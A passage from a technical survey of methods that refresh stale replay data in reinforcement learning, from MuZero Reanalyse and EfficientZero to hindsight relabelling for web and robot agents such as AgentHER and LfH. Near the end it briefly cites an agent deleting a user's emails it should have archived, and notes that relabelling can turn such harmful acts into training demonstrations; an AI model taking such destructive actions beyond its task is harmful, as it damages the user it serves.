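where v counts how often the agent has already trained on the transition, L is the model's error on it, and ε is a small constant. With their settings of c = 10,000 and β = 0.7, the first term is 10,000 when v is 0 and about 280 when v is 10.

In one test, a ball appeared in an empty arena after 500,000 steps. Agents with Curious Replay began to interact with it within 50,000 steps, more than six times sooner than the baseline. Another test released restraints on the agent's limbs after 500,000 steps, which changed what its movements could do. After another 250,000 steps, the average return over three tasks was 508 with Curious Replay and 121 with ordinary replay. On Crafter, a survival game in which each new tool opens up new activities, Curious Replay raised DreamerV3's score from 14.5% to 19.4%.

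The benefit was less clear when the environment did not change. On 20 standard control tasks, DreamerV3 scored about the same with either kind of replay, and DreamerV2's average score fell from 716 to 644.

Curious Replay does not remove or correct stale records, and it could even replay some of them more often. Once the model has learned a new outcome, an old record that contradicts it produces a large error, which raises the record's priority. This may matter little when a change mainly introduces new situations, as the ball did. Kauvar and colleagues say they did not design the method for changing rewards, such as those in LoCA.

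The opposite approach is to give records with large errors less weight. In experiments with a simulated walking robot, Yang and colleagues found that this did not help. After the motors permanently lost half their strength, the return averaged 163, compared with 177 for ordinary replay of the full history. One likely reason is that a model trained mostly on old data predicts those data well, so the stale records keep their weight.

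A buffer designed to keep a wide variety of past experience did much better, with a return of 387 after the same change. Replaying only the newest 10,000 transitions gave 323. The varied buffer roughly matched the full history when the old dynamics kept coming back, but it lost about 120 points when nothing changed.

Yang and colleagues also tried clearing the buffer once, when the dynamics changed. In a separate set of runs, this gave a return of 425 after the permanent change, compared with 288 for the short window and 220 for the full history. But when the old dynamics returned periodically, clearing it once lowered the return from 487 to 312. Overwriting every old outcome with the current model's prediction would carry a similar risk, unless the program also kept the originals.

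A robot would have to work out for itself which kind of change it faces. Yang and colleagues estimated this from how strongly the joints responded to each motor command. Their detector found the permanent change within one episode in all five runs. A rule based on its estimates picked the better of the full history and the short window in 19 of 24 recorded training histories, but in only three of the five where motor strength was permanently halved. The analysis used complete recordings, so it does not show that a robot could make these decisions while still learning.

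### Going back to a stored state and acting again

If the agent has a simulator that it can reset to any state, it does not have to predict the new outcome. Du, Warnell and colleagues (2020), in *Lucid Dreaming for Experience Replay*, introduced LiDER, which does this for experience that is stale because the policy has improved. It works as follows:

1. It picks a random stored state and resets the simulator to it.
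2. It runs the current policy from there until the agent loses a life or the game ends.
3. It compares the new return with the stored one.
4. If the new return is higher, it trains on the new trajectory and stores it in a second buffer.

LiDER keeps only the stored state and replaces the actions, rewards and later states that followed it. The simulator supplies the true outcomes, so there is no model error. These outcomes would also be correct after the environment changed, if someone had updated the simulator. However, each new attempt uses additional simulator steps, and a physical robot can't usually return directly to an earlier state.

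Du and colleagues tested LiDER on six Atari games, with eight runs per game. LiDER beat the same algorithm without refreshed experience in all six, even though its total of 50 million steps included those used to refresh experience. In Ms. Pac-Man, about 40% of the new attempts beat the stored return. On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, the baseline learned nothing and LiDER reached a reasonable score.

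Keeping only the better results can make the agent too optimistic. Suppose that in some state the policy chooses equally often between a safe action that always returns 6 and a gamble that returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is worth 5, so the safe action is better. LiDER stores a new attempt in the second buffer only if it beats the old one, which has the following probabilities:

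| New attempt | Old returns that it beats | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action, return 6 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 |
| Gamble, return 10 | 0 or 6 | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 |
| Gamble, return 0 | None | 0 |

Successful gambles make up 60% of the second buffer and failed ones never enter it, so an agent that learned only from this buffer would value the gamble at 10. As with hindsight bias, the program selects data by their outcomes. LiDER also learns from new experience, where gambles do fail, which should correct part of the error. Its replay step does not help correct it, because it uses only records whose return is above the agent's current value estimate.

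The selection is much less of a problem in a deterministic game, where a higher return comes from a better sequence of actions that the agent can repeat. Du and colleagues also tried storing every new attempt, whether or not it beat the old one. This did worse in four of the six games and about equally well in the other two, so the selection helped more than it hurt in these games. They did not test environments in which high returns were often due to luck.

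## Keeping the transitions and recomputing the learning targets

Even when a recorded step is still accurate, its learning target can be out of date, as in Murphy's corridor. Ordinary Q-learning avoids stale targets by recalculating them whenever it draws a transition, which takes little computation. Other agents get their targets from a computationally intensive search and store the results, so they need a way to refresh them.

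This is the mildest kind of rewriting, because the state, action, reward and next state all stay as recorded.

### Targets from a tree search

The best-known agent of this kind is MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*. MuZero is not given the rules of a game. Its network turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. The network predicts the reward and the next hidden state from a hidden state and an action. It also predicts a policy and a value for each hidden state.

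Before each move, MuZero explores possible futures in this learned model with a Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation does the following:

1. It moves down the tree, choosing in each state the action with the highest Q + cP√N/(1 + n). Here Q is the average return found so far, P is the policy network's probability for the action, n is how often the search has tried it, N is the total for all actions in that state, and c is about 1.25.
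2. When it reaches an action that it has not tried, it uses the model to predict the next state and its value.
3. It updates the averages along the path.

MuZero runs 50 simulations per move in Atari games and 800 in board games. If 30 of 50 simulations begin with "left", 15 with "right" and 5 with "jump", the search gives these actions probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. MuZero draws its move from these probabilities and trains the policy network to predict them, which improves the network because the search looks ahead.

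The value target adds up n recorded rewards and the search's estimate ν of the value after that:

z_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γⁿ⁻¹r_{t+n−1} + γⁿν_{t+n}.

A search run early in training relies on a poor model and poor value estimates. If the agent keeps training on the stored results, it learns to imitate its earlier mistakes.

### Searching again from old states

Reanalyse, which the 2019 paper introduced as a variant of MuZero, refreshes these targets:

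1. It draws a state from the replay buffer.
2. It converts the stored observations into a hidden state with the latest network.
3. It runs a new search from there.
4. It trains the policy network on the new search probabilities.
5. It recalculates the value target with a recent copy of the network.

The agent never takes the actions that the new search recommends. The recorded actions and rewards still train the model, so Reanalyse assumes that the environment has not changed.

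Schrittwieser and colleagues changed several other settings at the same time, mainly to reuse data more often without overfitting:

| Setting in Atari games | MuZero | With Reanalyse |
|---|---|---|
| Updates with a fresh policy target | None | 80% |
| Recorded rewards in the value target | 10 | 5 |
| Training samples per state | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Weight of the value error | 1 | 0.25 |

MuZero Reanalyse was tested on 57 Atari games with 200 million frames per game, or about 925 hours of play. Its median score was 731%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. The best earlier agent with the same amount of data, LASER, had scored 431%. MuZero without Reanalyse reached 2,041%, but used 20 billion frames. These results set records in 2019, but they do not show how much the fresh targets contributed, since LASER did not use search.

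### From two billion frames to none

Schrittwieser, Hubert and colleagues (2021) extended the method in *Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* by varying the Reanalyse fraction, the share of targets that come from stored data instead of new play. At 100%, the agent learns entirely from a fixed dataset, and they called this version MuZero Unplugged.

The number of searches and network updates was the same in every run, so a higher fraction meant less new data:

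| Frames per game | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1,332% | 4,094% |
| 200 million | 1,006% | 2,856% |
| 20 million | 127% | 451% |

The first tenfold cut in data lowered the median score by about a quarter, and the second lowered it by 87%. With 20 million frames, 99.5% of the targets came from reanalysis. The agent still beat the human tester in the median game, but recomputing the targets did not make up for the missing experience.

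The offline tests give better evidence about the targets themselves. The data came from an older agent, DQN, playing 46 Atari games. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained the same kind of network on three different policy targets, and then let it act either directly from its policy or with a search. The table shows median normalised scores:

| Policy target | Acting from the policy network | Acting with a search |
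|---|---|---|
| The recorded actions | 54% | 170% |
| Recorded actions that the value network rates highly | 156% | 173% |
| A fresh search | 203% | 265% |

Fresh search targets gave the best results in both cases. MuZero Unplugged matched or beat the agent that produced the data in 44 of the 46 games.

The method needed one change for robots with continuous movements. Because the search can consider only a sample of the possible actions, and the current policy might never propose the recorded one, the program adds the recorded action to the sample and gives it a prior probability of 25%. Over nine simulated control tasks, the average return was 602, compared with 487 for the best competing method. But on the simplest task, balancing a pole, it scored 343 while another method scored 869. The dataset for that task had only 40 episodes, and the network overfitted.

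### Why the value target still depends on the old policy

A new search makes the policy target independent of what the agent did after reaching the state. The value target still depends on the old policy's actions, because its sum includes rewards that followed from them.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for reaching a charger and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Under the current policy, it drives straight there, so a position d steps away has a value of 0.9ᵈ⁻¹. In an old record, the robot started three steps away, moved one step closer, then turned around and drove away for four steps.

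The first move is worth 0.81 under the current policy, which would continue to the charger. Even if all the agent's value estimates are correct, the target depends on how much of the old journey it includes:

| Recorded steps in the target | Target |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.35 |

The five-step target undervalues a good first move when bad moves came after it. Importance weights would correct this off-policy bias but increase variance.

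A shorter horizon has a drawback too. Suppose another record shows the robot driving straight to the charger from five steps away, at a time when all its value estimates are still zero. The five-step target is 0.9⁴ = 0.66, which is correct immediately. The one-step target is 0 because it relies on the agent's estimate for the next state, which stays wrong until the reward has propagated back to it one step at a time.

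Schrittwieser and colleagues found that this drawback can outweigh the bias. With 20 million frames and 99.5% reanalysis, they replaced the five-step target with the new search's value for the state itself, which does not depend on the old actions. The median score fell from 127% to 115%, and the mean from 451% to 386%. They suggest that relying on the agent's own estimates too early does more harm than including the old policy's actions.

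### EfficientZero's correction

*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, a version of MuZero for agents with only 100,000 steps of experience per game, or about two hours of play. With so little data, the agent has to reuse very old transitions. EfficientZero therefore shortens the horizon as data age and runs a new search at the end:

z_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + … + γˡ⁻¹r_{t+l−1} + γˡν_{t+l},

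l = 5 − ⌊(age in updates)/30,000⌋, but at least 1.

The brackets mean rounding down. Targets use five recorded rewards for transitions up to 30,000 updates old, four for those up to 60,000, and so on. Training lasts 120,000 updates, so even the oldest transitions use two. If the robot's bad journey were 70,000 updates old, the horizon would be three steps and the target would rise from 0.35 to 0.53, removing about 40% of the error.

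Over 26 games, EfficientZero's mean score was 194% of the human level and its median was 109%. Without the correction, these fell to 148% and 84%. Removing the correction lowered the score from 17,264 to 4,897 in Up'n Down, hardly changed it in Breakout, and raised it from 149 to 256 in Amidar.

Ye and colleagues also measured the error of the value targets in Up'n Down. They took data from five stages of training and estimated the true values by playing the game with the final agent. The correction reduced the error by 21% for data from update 40,000 and by 10% for the newest data. This supports their explanation, but most of the error remained at every stage.

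They then tested the shorter horizon and the new search separately on eight games, including these five:

| Game | Neither | New search only | Shorter horizon only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,706 | 3,263 | 6,288 | 6,219 |
| Breakout | 469 | 427 | 388 | 389 |
| Q*bert | 3,948 | 7,945 | 14,738 | 15,269 |
| Seaquest | 1,248 | 1,292 | 876 | 1,321 |
| Up'n Down | 3,240 | 4,772 | 9,926 | 10,238 |

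The shorter horizon accounts for most of the gain and adds no computation, whereas the additional search doubles the work of reanalysis. However, the scores are noisy. In Q*bert, the agent without the correction scored 3,948 in this test but 13,638 in the main ablation, almost as much as the full method. The runs in the main ablation were 20% longer, which may explain part of the difference.

Ye and colleagues say the correction is unnecessary when data are plentiful. A successor, *EfficientZero V2* (2024), uses a mixed target. It keeps the multi-step sum of recorded rewards early in training and for recent data. For older data later in training, it ignores the recorded rewards and uses a value averaged over the simulated paths of a new search. This delays reliance on the model until it has had time to improve.

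### Adding up several relabelled rewards

HER has the same problem when it uses multi-step targets. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2021) studied this in *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*. Multi-step HER gives n consecutive transitions the same hindsight goal, recomputes their rewards and adds them up. With one-step targets, only the transition that reaches the goal has the reward for reaching it in its target, while with three-step targets the two transitions before it do as well.

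For policies that always choose the same action in the same state, Yang and colleagues showed that the target falls short of the true value by

B = Σ γⁱ [Q(s_{t+i}, π(s_{t+i})) − Q(s_{t+i}, a_{t+i})],

where i runs from 1 to n − 1. Each bracket measures how much better the current policy's action is than the recorded one. For the robot's bad journey, the four terms are 0.154, 0.125, 0.101 and 0.082. They add up to 0.46, the difference between 0.81 and 0.35.

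Goal relabelling makes these terms larger, because the agent chose its actions for a different goal. The bias can therefore be large even if the policy has not changed since the agent recorded the data.

In tests with a simulated robot arm and a robot hand, performance clearly fell when n was large. The decline was worse when the hand had to move its fingertips to given positions than when the arm had to pick up an object. Importance weights would not help, because with continuous actions the current policy almost never chooses exactly the recorded action. Every weight after the first step is therefore zero, and only the one-step target remains.

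One of their two repairs averages targets with different horizons, giving less weight to longer ones:

ŷ = Σ λⁱ y⁽ⁱ⁾ / Σ λⁱ.

With three steps and λ = 0.7, as in most of their tests, the one-, two- and three-step targets get weights of 46%, 32% and 22%. The weighted average of the robot's targets of 0.81, 0.66 and 0.53 would be 0.70. This is closer to 0.81 than the three-step target alone, but some bias remains.

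Their other repair keeps the first recorded step and replaces the later actions with simulated ones. The program generates these by running the current policy in a learned transition model, conditioned on the hindsight goal. Model-based HER uses a similar simulation to choose a goal, but here the simulation supplies rewards for a goal already chosen. To limit the effect of model errors, the program gives the resulting multi-step target a weight of 29% and the one-step target 71%.

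Agents learned faster with either repair than with HER on eight simulated robot tasks. The weighted average did better on most arm tasks, and the model-based target did better with the robot hand, where the off-policy bias was larger. Using three steps instead of two made the model-based target worse, probably because model errors accumulated. Yang and colleagues also tried adding an estimate of B back to the target, but this worked less well, perhaps because the estimate relied on the same imperfect Q function the agent was trying to improve.

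### When old actions were better

These repairs still worked only for two or three steps. *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) extended multi-step HER to seven steps on robot tasks and ten in grid worlds.

Wu and Chen noticed another problem at the goal. In these tasks the episode continues after the robot arrives, because it has to stay there. With rewards of −1 and 0, a robot that stays at the goal should have a value of 0. But in old records it often drifts away again, and multi-step targets include the resulting penalties. This pushes the learned value of the goal below 0, which also lowers the values of all the states that lead to it. They therefore stop adding up recorded rewards once the robot reaches the goal, and use the current value estimate from there.

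They also argue that old actions are sometimes better than the current policy's. An old record might contain a shortcut that the agent has not yet learned to use, and a multi-step target would reveal it immediately. Their method therefore weights an error three times as heavily when the target is above the current estimate as when it is below. If half the targets for an action were 0.81 and half were 0.35, the agent would learn 0.70 instead of the average, 0.58.

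Like LiDER's selection of better results, this favours lucky records if outcomes are partly random. Wu and Chen limited their study to deterministic environments.

The full method had a higher success rate than one-step HER on four of eight tasks and about the same rate on the other four. It did worse than several multi-step methods at sliding a puck to a target with a robot arm, because the uneven weighting made its estimates slightly too optimistic. In the largest grid world, some runs succeeded more than 95% of the time and others only about 30%. Stopping the sum at the goal was the more dependable change, since adding it alone to the weighted average of horizons improved results on every task.

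### The cost of repeated searches

Refreshing targets with a search takes a lot of computation. Each EfficientZero update uses 256 short sequences and refreshes 99% of their policy targets, which requires more than a thousand searches of 50 simulations each. Training took seven hours per game on four graphics processors, and reanalysis was the main bottleneck.

Xuan, Niu and colleagues (2024) reduced this computation in *ReZero* by searching a stored trajectory backwards. The program finds the value of the last state, m, then moves to the previous state. The trajectory already records where the action taken there led, so the program scores that action as r + γm and does not explore its branch again. An agent in the middle of a game can't do this because it has not yet seen the next state.

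ReZero also refreshes the whole buffer at regular intervals instead of searching again for every batch, and collects new data without a search. The targets therefore become slightly stale between refreshes. The table shows how long each method took to reach 100,000 steps on a single worker:

| Game | MuZero | ReZero |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 4.0 hours | 1.0 hours |
| Breakout | 4.9 hours | 3.0 hours |
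| Seaquest | 10.1 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Gomoku | 15.3 hours | 4.5 hours |

On most Atari games, ReZero needed between a half and a quarter of the time and played about as well or better. In Pong, the average search was only 36% faster, so most of the saving came from running fewer searches. Xuan and colleagues also proved that the backward search converges to the best action as the number of simulations grows, but this does not guarantee a good result after 50 simulations. Any error in m also passes to the earlier states.

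*Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) trains a policy network to imitate a planner and uses a method called lazy reanalyze to refresh some of the planner's stored recommendations after every k updates. With the default of k = 10, only 0.8% of the training samples get a new plan, compared with 99% in EfficientZero. Refreshing less often reduced performance considerably, while refreshing more often took much more computation and brought no significant improvement. Lazy reanalyze added about 20% to the training time, and this small amount of refreshing was enough to keep the targets in a buffer of a million transitions useful for imitation.

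The searches can also run in parallel with training, which shortens the wait but does not reduce the number of searches. *MATCHA* (2026), a paper on teams of agents that plan by search, describes this arrangement as the usual one.

### Rewards from a newer reward model

A stored reward can also become stale if it comes from a learned model. In *PEBBLE* (2021), Lee, Smith and Abbeel trained agents from human preferences. A person watches pairs of short clips and chooses the better one, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. Each new round of answers changes the model, which changes the reward it assigns to behaviour already in the buffer.

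PEBBLE recomputes every stored reward whenever the reward model changes, so the agent doesn't learn from a mixture of old and new rewards. Suppose the buffer contains ten records of the same movement, eight with a reward of 0.2 from the old model and two with a reward of 0.9 from the new one. Without recomputing, the agent would learn an average of 0.34, which matches neither model's reward. Recomputing takes one evaluation per transition and leaves the stored states and actions unchanged. In a test with a simulated four-legged robot, it substantially improved performance.

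The method makes the rewards consistent with one another, but not necessarily correct. If the newest reward model does not match what the person wants, relabelling copies that error into the whole buffer. The agent's value estimates also reflect the old rewards until further updates bring them in line with the new ones.

### Stale memories in recurrent agents

A recurrent network keeps its memory of earlier steps as a list of numbers. When the program trains on a sequence from the middle of an episode, the stored memory comes from an older version of the network, which may have used the same numbers to represent something else. Starting from that memory can cause errors in the current network's output.

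Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues addressed this in *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced the agent R2D2. Running the current network from the start of the episode would be the most accurate solution, but it is slow when episodes are long. Starting with an empty memory takes little computation, but the agent loses everything it learned earlier in the episode.

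R2D2 stores the memory and can also use a burn-in period, in which the current network starts from the stored memory and runs over the first part of the sequence, for example 40 steps, without training on it. This lets the network rebuild the memory with its current weights before it trains on the remaining steps. In the paper's tests, starting from an empty memory gave the worst results, and combining stored memory with burn-in generally gave the best.

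Burn-in can recover only information that the stored memory or the replayed steps contain. If the agent saw a key 200 steps earlier and the current network can no longer read the old memory of it, 40 steps of burn-in will not recover that information. MuZero mostly avoids this problem in Atari games because it computes each hidden state from the last 32 stored frames and actions, though it cannot use anything earlier.

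## Rewriting the trajectories of language-model and robot agents

HER can relabel a failed trip automatically because a program can check which cell the robot reached. When goals are sentences, such as "find a vegan Italian restaurant that is open late", no formula can determine which instruction a trajectory fulfilled. A language model therefore has to write the new instruction, and another model, or at least the same model in a separate query, has to check it.

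Number puzzles such as Countdown, in which a language model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, are an exception. If the model misses, a program can replace the target with the number the answer did reach and confirm the new label with simple arithmetic.

### AgentHER

Ding (2026), in *AgentHER*, applied HER to language-model agents that browse websites and call online services. Developers usually train such agents only on successful trajectories and discard the rest, which Ding puts at 60% to 75% of the data. AgentHER keeps the failed trajectories as recorded and changes only their instructions:

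1. The program classifies each failure. It discards trajectories that contain nothing useful or have serious flaws, such as invented observations.
2. It lists what the agent achieved and the facts it found, using only what the observations support.
3. GPT-4o mini writes an instruction that the trajectory would satisfy and rates its own confidence from 0 to 1. It sees the list of achievements, plus the original instruction as a guide to style.
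4. A different model, Qwen2.5-72B, compares the new instruction with the full trajectory and gives its own rating. Both ratings have to reach a threshold, which worked best at 0.5. Otherwise GPT-4o mini tries again, up to three times in total.
5. The agent trains on the accepted pairs of instructions and trajectories.

If all attempts fail the check, the program can still accept an instruction that GPT-4o mini rated at 0.4 or higher, so it accepts some labels without the second model's approval.

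In the last step, the agent learns to imitate the recorded actions when given the new instruction. It also trains with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse examples. Here both examples contain the same trajectory τ, once with the new instruction and once with the old one, and the loss is

−w log σ(β [Δ(τ | new) − Δ(τ | old)]).

Δ(τ | g) is how much training has raised the log-probability of the trajectory τ under instruction g, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β is 0.1, and the weight w is lower for trajectories with worse flaws. The loss falls as the trajectory becomes more likely under the new instruction than under the old one. The agent therefore also learns that its behaviour did not fit the original instruction.

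Ding tested AgentHER on WebArena, which has tasks on sites such as a shop and a map service, and on ToolBench, which has tasks that require calls to online services. For WebArena, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced 3,000 failed and 500 successful trajectories on 612 tasks, and the program relabelled 71.5% of the failures. Another 200 tasks served as the test. The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

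| Training data | WebArena | ToolBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 44.6% |
| Failures with their original instructions | 13.9% | 54.8% |
| Successes only | 17.8% | 61.2% |
| Successes, plus summaries of how they worked (AWM) | 22.4% | 66.4% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% | 72.6% |

Across four models, AgentHER beat training on successes alone by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points. When Ding gave the failed trajectories random instructions instead of accurate ones, the Qwen model still succeeded on 20.4% of the WebArena tasks, 2.6 points more than with successes alone. So about 30% of the gain on those tasks may come from what the model can learn even from mislabelled trajectories, such as how to operate the websites.

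Relabelling the 3,000 failures cost $2.98. Ding then repeated the process twice on new failures from the trained model, but success rose only to 27.9% and then 28.2%. The share of failures that the program could relabel fell to 66%.

### Writing a path that the agent never took

*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, a method that rewrites the actions as well as the goal. A language model reads a trajectory, lists goals that the agent could have reached, and writes a short plan for each. In one example, an agent failed to pick up a grey key but saw a grey star on the way. The model wrote a three-step plan for picking up the star, although the agent had never tried to.

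Such a plan is a prediction, so the language model acts as a transition model. It only has to predict what would happen if the agent changed part of a path it had already taken, not how the whole environment behaves. ECHO puts the plans into the agent's prompt for later tasks and leaves the agent's network unchanged. If ECHO has two plans for the same goal, it keeps the shorter one.

Hu and colleagues tested ECHO with GPT-4o in ten small grid worlds, each with four rooms and four objects. The agent had to fetch a randomly chosen object 16 times, and everything returned to its starting place after each attempt. ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than that of an agent without memory and 42% higher than that of the next-best method.

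In a second test, an agent had to answer 248 questions by messaging simulated colleagues in five organisations. ECHO used about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the agent without memory and was more accurate. It was less accurate than Reflexion, a method that stores the model's general advice to itself. No method was best in every organisation.

Hu and colleagues tested the plans by giving the agent 40 of them from the grid worlds. The agent reached the goal 34 times. It departed from the plan in four of the six failures, and the plan contained an impossible step in the other two. This suggests that about 5% of the plans are faulty, though a sample of 40 is too small to rule out a rate of 15%.

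ECHO keeps the shorter of two plans, so a plan that doesn't work can stay in memory for a long time. If a plan leaves out a locked door and a later attempt reveals where the key is, the corrected plan is longer, and ECHO keeps the wrong one. The rule also compares the length of the text, not the number of moves, so it can favour a vague plan over a precise one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a plan that is too short could block better ones, but they say this is very rare because the model can decline to propose a goal. Deleting plans that fail would be a simple safeguard, but ECHO's update rule doesn't do this.

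An agent with a bad plan in its prompt can still react to what it sees, but the error may be harder to undo if the agent trains on the plan. Ding turned ECHO's rewritten trajectories into training data and got 21.6% on WebArena with the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with AgentHER's 26.5%. Ding suggests that rewriting the steps can amplify reasoning errors, but does not report how many of the rewritten trajectories would have failed.

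### Relabelling while the agent trains

AgentHER's first round uses a fixed set of failures from another model, whereas *Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) relabels the agent's own trajectories throughout training. At each training step, the agent attempts 18 tasks, and a larger language model lists every goal the agent achieved along the way, even if the agent completed the assigned task. A buffer keeps only the 100 most recent relabelled demonstrations, so the agent always learns from recent behaviour.

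Many of the recorded actions have nothing to do with the new goal, because the agent was trying to do something else. The larger model marks these actions as irrelevant, so the agent does not learn to imitate them.

On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the agent also had more than 3,200 expert demonstrations. Imitating these alone gave an average success rate of 75.9% in unfamiliar rooms, and adding relabelled trajectories raised it to 96.3%. The gain was smaller on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the average score rose from 62.6 to 66.5. Each WebShop trajectory can achieve only one goal, so there is less to relabel.

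BAGEL, which relabels trajectories once and then trains on the fixed data, reached 87.1% in the unfamiliar rooms. This suggests that fresh data help, although BAGEL also gives each trajectory only one label. The number of labels seems to matter a lot. In a single run, relabelling only the final goals of failed trajectories gave 70.2%, which was worse than imitating the experts alone.

*Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* applies relabelling to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The method, LfH, builds on GRPO, which gives each attempt in a group with the same instruction an advantage of

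A = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R,

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If all the attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the robot learns nothing from them.

When a group's average reward is below 0.8, LfH picks one failed attempt and shows the video to a vision-language model, along with a list of the objects in the scene. The model writes an instruction that matches what the robot did, or answers "Nothing" if the robot never touched an object. In a separate query, the same model scores every attempt in the group against the new instruction, so attempts that failed the original task can count as successes at the new one. The score is 1 for success, 0 for failure and 0.5 for uncertain cases.

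The robot chose its movements under the old instruction, so LfH needs an importance weight. On these robot tasks, the full product of ratios from hindsight policy gradients had a median of about 2 × 10⁻¹², and training with it did worse than ordinary GRPO. LfH therefore uses only the ratio for the current step, which had a median of 0.94. This introduces some bias.

On simulated tasks, LfH matched GRPO's best performance after 6 training steps, whereas GRPO needed about 30. In one task, closing a microwave, GRPO never succeeded, but LfH eventually reached a 94% success rate. Shuffling the new instructions among the groups reduced success to 0%, so accurate labels were essential here. Ding's agent, by contrast, improved somewhat even with random labels.

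A physical robot arm learned to put a green container in a bowl. After 160 attempts, it succeeded 56% of the time with LfH and 22% with GRPO, though each method had only one training run. The robot had often grabbed a roll of tape instead. GRPO counted those attempts only as failures, while LfH also used them as examples of moving the tape.

### Assigning credit without a new label

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) also uses the outcome to learn more from a trajectory, but keeps the original instruction and reward. Its method estimates how relevant each action was to the outcome and adjusts that action's share of the credit.

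After an episode, the program calculates the probability of each recorded action twice, using the model that chose it. The first calculation uses the original prompt. For the second, the program replaces the task in the prompt with an instruction to reach the final observation. An action with L tokens gets the score

p = exp[(1/L) Σ log π(token)],

which is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. Let u be the score with the outcome divided by the score without it. The credit for step t is then

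ρ γᵀ⁻ᵗ R, with ρ = u / (average u in the trajectory), limited to between 0.8 and 1.2.

Here R is the final reward and T is the last step. Suppose that knowing the outcome raises one action's score from 0.3 to 0.45 and leaves another's at 0.9. Their ratios are 1.5 and 1. If the average ratio in the trajectory is 1.3, dividing by it gives weights of 1.15 and 0.77, and the program raises the second to the lower limit of 0.8. The second action was already likely, so it gets no extra credit for being likely in hindsight.

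RELACE then compares the credit for actions taken in similar states. If a trajectory earned no reward, R is zero and so is every action's credit, whatever the ratios. Unlike HER and AgentHER, RELACE therefore can't turn a failure into a success at a different goal. If every attempt at a task fails, all the credits are zero and the comparison doesn't favor any action.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, RELACE succeeded on 96.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 79.4% of WebShop tasks. GiGPO, which compares actions in similar states without rescoring them once the outcome is known, reached 90.9% and 73.8%. Using only the score with the outcome gave 75.8% on WebShop, so dividing by the original score seems to help. However, RELACE used a much lower discount factor than GiGPO, which may account for some of its lead. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe the weights as measures of relevance, not cause. An action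 that didn't contribute to the outcome can still look more likely once the outcome is known.

### Achievements that did not happen

A generated label can describe something the agent never did. Li and colleagues checked 200 of their relabelled demonstrations by hand and found 20 errors. In one, the agent cooled a tomato using a fridge but was labelled as having put the tomato in the fridge. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* shows a robot that was told to put a wine bottle in a bowl and whose trajectory was labelled "pour the wine bottle's contents into the bowl".

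For AgentHER, three annotators judged a sample of relabelled WebArena trajectories. They rejected 5.9% of the labels that GPT-4o mini had accepted on its own (about 10 of 169) and 2.9% of those that a second model had also accepted (about 4 of 137). If the 137 were all among the 169, the second model removed 6 wrong labels and 26 correct ones. Using it may still be worthwhile, since success was 0.8 points higher with it.

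Even two models can miss an error. In one of Ding's examples, the original task was to list a software project's open issues that had not been updated for 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, filtered them down to the 8 recent ones, and reported "8 open issues". The new instruction was to list all open issues. Both models accepted this instruction because the 11 issues appear in the trajectory, but an agent that imitates the trajectory learns to leave out three of them.

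Other filters give doubtful labels less weight or let the model decline to give one. In LfH, removing the list of objects, the "Nothing" option or the "unsure" option slowed learning. The navigation method in *Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* compares the new instruction with the images from the route. If the instruction mentions a landmark that doesn't resemble anything in the images, the method gives the demonstration a lower weight.

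### Instructions that nobody would give

An accurate label can still be useless if it doesn't describe a kind of task the agent needs to learn. When an agent that was supposed to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet left a mug in the fridge, Li and colleagues' model relabelled this attempt as a demonstration of putting a mug in a fridge, which is at least one of the kinds of task in ALFWorld. Their method gives the model a list of valid task types, which an agent on the open web would not have.

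AgentHER prompts the model to write a natural request in the style of the original, and the navigation method includes a human-written instruction as an example for the same reason. But neither measure guarantees that anyone would want the task done. Ding's annotators judged only whether the trajectory fulfilled the new instruction, so the 2.9% error rate does not count pointless requests as errors. Ding also found that the new instructions covered 14 of 18 types of task, compared with 11 for the original successes, but this variety does not show that the tasks are useful.

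Some unintended achievements are harmful. If an agent deletes a user's emails when it should have archived them, its trajectory is a perfect demonstration of "delete my emails". Li and colleagues note that unintended goals may have little value or even be malicious. They suggest comparing new goals with real user instructions and filtering out harmful goals, but did not test this.

### Easy tasks crowding out hard ones

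Agents achieve easy goals by accident more often than hard ones, so relabelled data contain too many easy tasks. In Li and colleagues' expert demonstrations, tasks that required placing one object were about as common as tasks that required placing two, but in the relabelled data they were about twice as common. Examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the relabelled data, and with 800 expert demonstrations the agent succeeded at this task only 55% of the time.

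To counter this, they draw each demonstration with a probability proportional to

(n/T)^0.8 · n,

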